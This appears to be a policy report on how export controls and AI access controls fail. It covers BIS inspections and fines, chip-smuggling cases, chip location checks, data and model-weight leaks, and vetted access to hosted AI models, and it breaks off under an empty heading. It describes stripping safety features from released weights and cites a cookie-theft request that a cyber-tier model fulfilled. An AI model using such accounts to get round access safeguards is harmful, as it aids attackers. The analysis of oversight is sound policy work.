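BIS targets its checks. If only one export in 100 were sensitive enough to be worth diverting, and BIS checked only those, a diverted shipment would be 100 times as likely to be checked as under random selection. The chance of catching the smuggler would rise to about 62%. If only half of the checks on diverted goods exposed the diversion, that chance would be about 39%.

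| Assumption | Chance of catching a smuggler who diverts 1 shipment | Chance of catching a smuggler who diverts 100 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| BIS picks at random and every check works | 0.01% | 1% |
| Targeting is 100 times better and every check works | 1% | 62% |
| Targeting is 100 times better and half the checks work | 0.5% | 39% |

The hundredfold improvement is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on this figure. Nobody outside BIS can calculate the actual improvement, and the audits give little reason to think that BIS can either.

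The difference between the two columns matters more than any single figure. A smuggling business that needs a steady supply risks being caught with every delivery, while a buyer that needs one large delivery, like our Thai company with its 500 chips, takes that risk once and probably gets away with it even under the more generous assumptions. This is a reason to visit the buyer of every very large or dangerous shipment and to visit the rest selectively.

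The formula also assumes that checks are independent, but real checks affect one another. A smuggler who has fooled one inspector has a good chance of fooling the next, so the true odds of detection may be lower than the formula gives. But one visit that finds a problem can lead BIS to all the other goods the same buyer has received, if a specialist follows up.

### Whether the fines deter

BIS doesn't have to catch most offenders if the penalty is large enough to make the attempt a bad bet. In the simplest model, a seller compares the gain from an illegal sale with the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. The penalty deters if:

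chance of detection × penalty > gain

The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. For any sale above about $187,000, the maximum is therefore twice the value. If the seller of such goods has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most 2% of the value of the sale, and a seller who stands to make more than that still profits on average. The expected fine can be a much larger share of a small sale. A 1% chance of a $374,474 fine is equivalent to about $3,700, more than a third of the value of a $10,000 shipment.

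In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay BIS $252 million for exports to a party on the Entity List. The fine was the legal maximum of twice the value of the exports, which implies that they were worth about $126 million. Suppose a company expected to keep half of that, or $63 million, as profit. A $252 million fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 25%. With a 10% profit margin, a chance above 5% would be enough.

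Large exporters are probably more likely to be caught breaking the rules than the inspection figures suggest. BIS also hears from informants, banks, competitors and intelligence agencies, and a big company has many employees who could report it. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can take away a company's right to export, which might cost far more than the fine. The simple calculation leaves out these factors because there is no good way to put numbers on them.

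BIS can fine a seller for every shipment it can prove, so the expected fine depends heavily on whether investigators can trace one bad shipment to the others. Take the smuggler with 100 equal shipments and a 62% chance of being caught at least once. If BIS fines the seller only for the shipments that its visits expose, the expected fine is about 2% of the value of all 100. If each discovery leads investigators to the whole series, it is about 125%. The seven missing leads in the Russia audit could therefore have weakened deterrence more than one would expect from so few, because each might have exposed other shipments.

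Fines are much less effective against the foreign buyer who diverts the goods. BIS may have no practical way to collect from a shell company in another country. If it blacklists the company, the owners may start another.

BIS has become tougher on the companies it can reach. Civil and criminal penalties together rose from about $16 million in 2024 to the $324 million it reported for 2025. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that businesses used to treat violations as a cost of doing business and that this has changed. The totals don't establish that change, because a few large cases dominate them. Cadence Design Systems, a chip-design software company, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. The totals also don't show how many violators BIS missed, which would matter to a company deciding whether to break the rules.

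Penalties can also come years after the violation. The German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a license, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The shipments began in September 2020 and continued for four years, but the penalty didn't come until June 2026. An executive who approved the first sale could have received several bonuses and left the company by then.

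The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, as saying the current fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors." A House bill would raise the maximum civil fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025). Senators Andy Kim and John Kennedy have introduced a bill with the same name and aim, according to *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports* (Office of Senator John Kennedy).

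Raising fines from twice a sale's value to four times would help, but it would not make up for a very low chance of detection. If that chance is 1%, the expected fine on a large sale would rise from 2% of its value to 4%. Higher fines also hit companies that break complicated rules by mistake. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that the government has been doing less training and outreach for exporters while penalties rise. That seems a poor combination for companies that want to comply.

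### Inspectors and money

BIS had very few people abroad until recently. During the period of the Russia audit, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations. It had 12 officers in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 officers made 88% of that fiscal year's checks, they averaged about 135 each, or more than two a week, often in several countries. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* objected that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer would have had to check the Thai forecasters as well as buyers in Malaysia and Singapore.

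By July 2026, Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas. He asked Congress for funding to have 65 and to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The unit's budget would rise from $122 million in fiscal 2026 to $301 million in fiscal 2027. The request for BIS as a whole is $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

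The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $303 million in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but Congress gave it $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary of the final bill.

GAO reported that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024, but 104 of the 182 additional positions went to a new office that protects American technology supply chains. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, while annual end-use checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023. About 9% of all funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

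If BIS gets its 65 officials, and checks in China and Hong Kong rise in proportion, there would be 2.6 times as many checks there as in 2024. Assuming targeting 100 times better than random and inspectors who are never fooled, the chance of catching at least one of 100 diverted shipments would rise from 62% to about 92%. The chance of catching a single diverted shipment would still be only about 2.5%. Chips that can report their own location might eventually make some inspection visits unnecessary.

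It is hard to tell whether 65 is the right number. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS said it had used a staffing model to set its proposed numbers, but it did not include the model in the material it gave GAO. It has also declined to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, the obvious starting point for deciding how many inspectors to hire.

More inspectors alone would not have fixed most of the failures in the audits. In most of the 76 late cases from China, someone had already made the visit, and the file was waiting for a desk specialist. Agents who might have investigated were also busy, averaging 26 cases and 19 leads each in mid-2025. The 2027 request includes 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. BIS also plans to replace its old computer systems, but it has no plans to add automatic reminders to the current one in the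 meantime, so supervisors will have to keep looking for overdue files by hand.

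## How technology passes from approved holders to others

In one of the largest AI chip smuggling cases so far, the buyer allegedly filled a warehouse with fake servers for inspectors to count, so better paperwork alone would not have stopped the smuggling. People have also diverted personal data, AI model weights and access to hosted models, usually with much less effort. In the best publicly documented cases, the supplier tended to learn of the diversion late and from somebody else. Only a supplier that still ran the technology itself could then stop people from using it.

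### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company with conspiring to send its servers to China without a license. The fullest official account is the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which uses code names for the manufacturer and the buyer. One defendant has since pleaded guilty, but the details remain allegations.

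Prosecutors say Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, helped run the scheme with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1," to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. Prosecutors say a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

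Super Micro had a compliance team that was supposed to prevent this. To get the orders past the team, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. A seller's customer check normally depends on its staff trying to find out the truth about the buyer, but in this case a Super Micro senior vice president was allegedly helping the buyer lie.

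Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the department's March account, at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The account gives no figure for other periods. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as diverted, which may be right.

The conspirators allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, its auditors were shown a warehouse of these dummies. Some were used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates to that December. Before the inspection, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer," and another broker unpacked the dummies, used a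 hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them, and put them back in Super Micro's boxes. The warehouse's security cameras filmed them doing this.

The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection, so it may not have worked. But even a perfect inspection would have come too late to keep the $510 million worth of servers out of China, because they had left about three months before Super Micro's auditors arrived and about seven months before the Commerce officer did.

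A better inspection would still have helped with later orders, and it could have been simple. A serial number on a sticker does not reliably identify a server, because the sticker can be moved to another machine. An inspector who picked a few boxes at random and had the servers switched on would have found that they did not work.

### Pleas and new charges

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company that Nvidia had accepted as a customer.

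| Defendant | Alleged part in the scheme | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Directed orders from inside Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Chang | Directed orders from the Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Sun | Arranged orders and staged dummy servers | Pleaded guilty on October 8 |
| Shao | Financed purchases and coordinated shipments to China | Fugitive |

Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish that Liaw, Chang or Shao joined it, or confirm every detail in the indictment. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports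 that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena.

The indictment links the Chinese electronics company Shao runs to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). He allegedly used companies he owned to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The Justice Department says one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

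Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Megaspeed. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process, and says it has blocked business with Megaspeed since February 2025. If so, the $510 million worth of servers went to China after the block. This shows that blocking one company achieves little when others can place the order, though the servers weren't necessarily for Megaspeed. Megaspeed said in November that its business was lawful and that it had procedures for following US export rules.

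A week before the indictment, Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly financial filing while it examines possible export control violations, and says it is cooperating with the government.

### The smaller Nvidia cases

The Justice Department brought several other cases in 2025 and 2026, and its announcements describe similar methods on a smaller scale.

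In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles, with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The company was founded shortly after the United States began requiring licenses for such chips in 2022. According to the complaint, it shipped goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

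In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida accused four people of exporting 400 Nvidia A100 chips through other countries between October 2024 and January 2025. The four allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a real estate transaction. Agents stopped two further exports, one of supercomputers containing H100 chips and one of 50 H200 chips. Prosecutors allege that more than $3.8 million in payments came from China.

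In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. He and his company had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan.

Prosecutors have continued to bring cases. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over an alleged server export scheme, according to Prior (2026). Constantin reports that US prosecutors charged a California man around the start of October 2026 with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

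The defendants in these cases never asked licensing officials to approve a sale to China, so they do not seem to have deceived those officials. Several schemes began with an ordinary purchase inside the United States, which is how GAO's undercover investigators had bought night-vision scopes. The main obstacle to such a purchase was the seller's own check on the customer. In the Super Micro case, too, the approval that mattered came from the manufacturer's compliance team.

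The payments would have been a better clue than the shipping address. Smugglers can rent a warehouse in Malaysia fairly cheaply, but a small company there (or a Florida realtor) can't easily pay for millions of dollars' worth of chips without money from the real customer. A seller who asked where the money came from would have had a good chance of noticing the smuggling. That question is harder to answer when a wealthy middleman finances the purchases, as prosecutors allege Shao did. These cases also include only smugglers who were caught, and others may hide their payments better.

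Diversion schemes need many people, including brokers, warehouse workers and freight companies. Any of them could report the others, which could save inspectors a lot of work. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

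### Chips that report their location

Congress has favored a technical remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check whether anyone has diverted them.

The most ambitious version uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

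greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Bangkok contacts one of the Thai flood-forecasting company's chips and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the signal has to make a round trip, so the chip can be at most 750 kilometers away, which is closer than any part of China. A chip in Hong Kong, about 1,700 kilometers from Bangkok, would take at least 11 milliseconds to reply, and longer over a real cable.

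A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot speed it up. Routing the signal through a computer in Bangkok doesn't help, because the signal still has to travel to the chip in Hong Kong and back. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device in Thailand, which a good design should make very difficult.

Measuring a chip's response time is better at confirming that the chip is where it should be than at proving that it was smuggled. A slow response might mean that the chip is in China or that the network in Thailand is busy. Repeating the test helps because only the fastest response counts. But a chip that never responds may be in China, broken, disconnected for security or still in its box.

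#### What it would have caught

The dummy servers did not work, so they could not have responded, whatever stickers were on them. If Company-1 had claimed to be running its servers, thousands of unresponsive chips would have been a clear warning sign.

Company-1 claimed to be storing the servers, so no one would have expected them to respond to a location check. The check would have exposed the scheme only if the rules also set a deadline for switching the chips on. With a deadline of 30 days after delivery, Super Micro could have become suspicious by mid-June 2025 and refused further orders. It would still have lost most or all of the $510 million shipment, because the servers left so quickly.

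The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 may not cover the smaller cases, because it applies to chips that someone exports or transfers abroad. As far as the seller knows, a chip sold to a Florida realtor is staying in the country. The check would help in such cases only if manufacturers put it in every chip, which they might do to avoid making two kinds.

A location check, like an inspection that counts chips, would miss a Chinese customer renting computing time in Thailand or an approved buyer who starts using the chips for prohibited work. Older chips would need new software to support location checks, and smugglers would have an incentive not to install it.

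#### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Because its use is voluntary, the tool is of little help against dishonest customers, but it makes the claim of infeasibility harder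 to believe.

The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. A timing test alone needs little more than a key and a short reply, so the danger depends a lot on how much else manufacturers build in. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, argues that the test would protect privacy and that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. That seems right for buyers like the flood forecasters, who could prove every day where their chips are, while an inspector might confirm it once in several years.

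#### What the bill would require

The Chip Security Act may not lead to timing tests. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed substitute text, lists them as one of several options. Another is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. An American company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad could instead certify that it still has them all.

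Audits are the weak option because the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared for one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits can be announced in advance, so a dishonest buyer could get ready. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects to the deadlines. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirement, which can rely only on techniques that are already feasible.

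Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By December 3, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the bill seemed likely to become law. It was not yet law on December 8, the date on the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

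### Facebook data and Cambridge Analytica

No comparable test exists for copied data. The best-known case of diverted data began with an academic's app.

Facebook used to let outside developers collect data about their apps' users and those users' friends. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected data this way through a personality quiz app. He had told Facebook that the app was for academic research. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to the company behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump.

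Facebook's rules forbade developers to sell or pass on user data, but Kogan's terms told users that he could do so. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, admitted to a British parliamentary committee in 2018 that the company had not read all of those terms.

Facebook did review the app once. It told Congress that Kogan applied in May 2014 for continued access to detailed data under stricter new rules, and that the company refused because the app did not need the data to work. The refusal was right, but it made no difference during the months that mattered, because existing apps had a year to adjust and Kogan's could keep collecting data under the old rules.

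Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, when The Guardian reported that the Cruz campaign was using the data. Facebook removed the app and told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. Kogan certified in 2016 that he had done so, and Cambridge Analytica signed its own certificate in 2017. Facebook accepted these assurances without inspecting any computers.

In March 2018, more than two years after The Guardian's story, Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica from its platform. The next day, The New York Times and The Observer reported that copies of the data still existed. Times reporters had seen some of the raw data. Facebook then sent auditors to the firm's London office, but they had to stop when the British data protection regulator began its own investigation.

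Requiring a certificate of deletion can help when an organization is careless, because somebody has to look for the files before signing. The certificate is also useful in court if it turns out to be false. But it is weak evidence that the data are gone, because even an honest signer may not know who else has a copy.

The 87 million people lost control of their data whether or not it helped either campaign. Historians still disagree about how much it helped, and there is little evidence that it changed many votes.

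### LLaMA's first week

Model weights are as easy to copy as data and are far more useful to a stranger, who can run the model straight away.

Meta announced its first LLaMA language models on February 24, 2023. To let researchers study them, it offered the weights under a noncommercial license to people at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. Meta would decide on each application separately. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops.

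Meta has not said who made the files public. An approved researcher may have shared them, which would be diversion by a real licensee, or an outsider may have obtained them with a borrowed university email address, which would be a failure to check identity.

Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. It did not say how many it approved, but even a very reliable group of researchers would have been risky at that scale. Suppose a developer gives weights to 1,000 people, each of whom has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one does is:

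1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

A developer that misjudges one licensee may lose control of the whole model, whereas a chip exporter that misjudges one small customer loses only that customer's chips. Giving the weights to only ten licensees would reduce the chance of a leak to about 1%, but it would exclude nearly all the researchers Meta wanted to help.

A developer could hide a different mark in each licensee's copy to trace leaks. This might deter a researcher with a career to protect, but it would do less to deter someone who had applied under a false name, and it would not recover leaked files.

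In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. The following month, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. The LLaMA leak may have made that decision easier, since it had already shown that the application form did little to control access, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want its models widely used.

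### Outsiders with access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept the model's weights to itself. It gave access only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model through an Anthropic contractor's environment.

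At least one member of the group reportedly had some legitimate access through work for a contractor. The group said it was curious about the model and had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic could in principle compare this account with its records of what the group asked the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

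The selected organizations do not seem to have done anything wrong. Anthropic could have checked each of them perfectly and still had this problem, because the outsiders never applied. UK Biobank had a similar problem at two of the Chinese hospitals, where people outside the approved projects reportedly used registered researchers' accounts. A review of licensees therefore has to include everyone who can access the technology while working for the supplier, such as contractors who test it or maintain the computers. They often get access through a hiring process or a service contract, and nobody asks them for an end-use statement.

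### What the suppliers could do once they knew

Facebook, Meta and Anthropic seem to have learned of the diversion from journalists or a public post. The public record does not clearly show who first alerted Super Micro.

| Technology | What the supplier could still do | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's servers | Refuse further sales, parts and repairs | Use of the servers already in China |
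| Facebook's data | Suspend the app and the firm, demand deletion, go to court | Copies it could not find |
| LLaMA's weights | Ask websites to remove the files | Use of copies on private computers |
| Access to Mythos Preview | Close the route and examine the records | Anything the outsiders had already learned |

Facebook had the most unused leverage. Cambridge Analytica's business depended partly on reaching voters through Facebook, so a suspension in 2015 would have hurt the company. Facebook could also have required an inspection as a condition of staying on the platform. The inspection might not have found every copy of the data, but it would have given Facebook more evidence than a signature.

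Super Micro can refuse to deal with Company-1, but the Chinese customers may be able to buy spare parts from other smugglers. Agents arrested Sun and Liaw in the United States. Chang and Shao remain free, as presumably are the people now using the servers.

Chip suppliers could have control closer to Anthropic's if their products contained a remote off switch. Diverted servers would then be worth much less, and smugglers' customers might stop buying them. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, arguing that such a switch would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. Foreign buyers might well agree, since even a law-abiding hospital in Bangkok would have to trust that neither a hacker nor a future US government would ever turn off its computers.

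## Monitoring approved users of hosted AI models and cloud services

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can shut off a customer's access, a kind of control that Nvidia refused to build into its chips. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used that control to offer vetted customers hacking and biology capabilities that they withhold from everyone else. Both companies can see signs of misuse that an export inspector could not. But neither seems to have published how often vetted customers misuse the models. Monitoring also works much less well when customers keep their own records, buy through another company or use the model on government systems.

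### Why the developer keeps the model

Shevlane argues for hosting partly because someone who has a model's file can retrain the model to remove its safety features. Publishing only part of the file doesn't help much. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text, by leaving out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was useless without that code, but users who could replace the code had a chatbot with no restrictions.

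A developer that hosts its model can enforce rules that would be hard to build into the model itself. For example, it can turn away customers who plan to use a language model for medical diagnosis, which is easier than removing all medical content from the training data. It can also offer different capabilities to different customers, limit how many requests each one sends, and change the rules after an unexpected problem.

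This gives a lot of power to a company with commercial interests. Shevlane takes the objection seriously, but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. He also doubts that publishing a model gives the public much say over it, since each user can do as they like and nobody can set common rules.

### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

OpenAI tried an early form of this with GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020. Developers who wanted to build a product on the model had to get OpenAI's approval first. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking out keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including tools for writing social media posts, case by case.

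OpenAI preferred products with a narrow purpose, so it would probably have approved a chatbot that answered only math questions, but probably not one that talked about anything. The developer could keep the chatbot narrow by putting a few sample questions and answers ahead of each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics. These samples passed through OpenAI's servers with each question, so OpenAI could in theory notice if the developer later dropped them.

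Users could still misuse a product after it was approved. In 2021 OpenAI found through monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, according to Wired. OpenAI told the game's maker, Latitude, to stop it. The same year OpenAI asked the programmer Jason Rohrer to add automated monitoring to Project December, a service that one man had used to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée. Rohrer refused and lost his access, according to The Register. OpenAI could not have forced either change if the developers had had their own copies of GPT-3.

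In March 2022 OpenAI reported that over the previous two years it had prepared mainly for dangers that researchers had predicted, such as political disinformation, but had also found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. That November it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. Reviewing every product by hand would have been hard to sustain as the number of developers grew. The reviews may still have prevented some misuse, since nobody knows how many bad products developers dropped or never proposed because of them.

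### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026, OpenAI brought back review before access for computer security work, through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. A request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or a criminal who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the program as a way to help the programmer, whom automatic safeguards often block, without helping the criminal. The program is now part of a suite called Daybreak.

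Suppose hospitals pay a consultant to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. If she applies to OpenAI as an individual, she needs a paid plan and at least one hardware security key (a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another machine) before she can start the identity check. OpenAI decides each request itself, considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. She must also agree to a policy against breaking into systems without permission or going beyond the permission she has.

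The hardware key makes it harder for outsiders to borrow an account, as they reportedly did with UK Biobank accounts. A thief who steals the consultant's password can't log in without the key, and the consultant can't easily share her account with people in other cities. She could still lend the key to a colleague at the next desk.

OpenAI offers three levels of access, which unlock different models.

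| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on several general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, for work like malware analysis and incident response |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations only, with a few exceptions | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra as well, and use of the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations with a further approval | A stronger specialist model, which customers can reach only from approved network addresses |

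An impostor who gets into Blue gains much less than one who gets into Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several weaknesses into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still declines most of these requests.

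One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompt and decrypts the cookies saved in the Chrome browser. A thief could use these cookies to log in as the victim, but a security consultant could also use them to show a hospital that it is vulnerable to such an attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request, while the other models in OpenAI's examples refused. OpenAI had said earlier, when describing access to GPT-5.5, that its safeguards would keep blocking credential theft even for vetted users. For Red customers, preventing this kind of misuse now depends more on reviewing the customer and less on the model's refusal.

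Approval covers only systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. When a consultant tests a hospital's systems, that permission is usually in their contract, which OpenAI does not see when she sends a request. OpenAI relies largely on her legal promise that she has permission, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on a buyer's signed statement.

After approval, automated systems look for suspicious activity. If they find enough, OpenAI may suspend access to the model while it reviews the activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. An organization can attach a separate identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI suspend one person after a human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, everyone in the organization may lose access, so honest organizations have a good reason to provide them.

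In *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organizations, OpenAI says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse." It says they reduce the risk in combination with other safeguards, but doesn't say by how much.

### Anthropic's programs

Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic started by giving Claude Mythos Preview, and later Claude Mythos 5, to a small, selected group of organizations that secure critical software. It aimed to give them time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

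Other security workers can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. In July it covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and each includes Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards. Individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply only for the Defense tier. Organizations with an enterprise plan or a developer account can apply for any tier.

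Anthropic's approval applies only to the uses that the customer described in the application, according to a customer's copy of the September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic monitors the account and may narrow or revoke the approval if the activity falls outside those uses. It still blocks prohibited work such as stealing data in bulk or building command-and-control systems, which hackers use to direct machines they have taken over. The approval covers one organization account, and an administrator must then assign it to particular workspaces, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

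NIH also limits researchers to the project they described, but it can't watch them work on downloaded data. Anthropic can compare a customer's requests with her application. If she said she tests hospitals' security and starts asking how to attack a particular bank, Anthropic can ask why. She may have found a new client, so Anthropic still has to rely partly on her explanation.

### Biology

Vetted organizations can also use Mythos 5.2 for biological research, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic decides which organizations qualify, as it does for the cyber program. The public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system could decline a risky biology question and pass it to a less capable model, according to the consulting firm IntuitionLabs.

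OpenAI described a similar program for life scientists in its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5. It said it would grant access one account at a time, after reviewing the applicant's research purpose, safety controls and security. It would stop blocking approved customers' questions about genetic engineering that could serve good or harmful ends, but would still block questions about making weapons.

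An established laboratory is probably easier to check than a freelance hacker, because it has a building, a publication record and usually a biosafety committee. But mistakenly approving a laboratory could do more harm, because nobody can take back knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, whereas a hospital can repair its network after a cyberattack.

### What the logs are for

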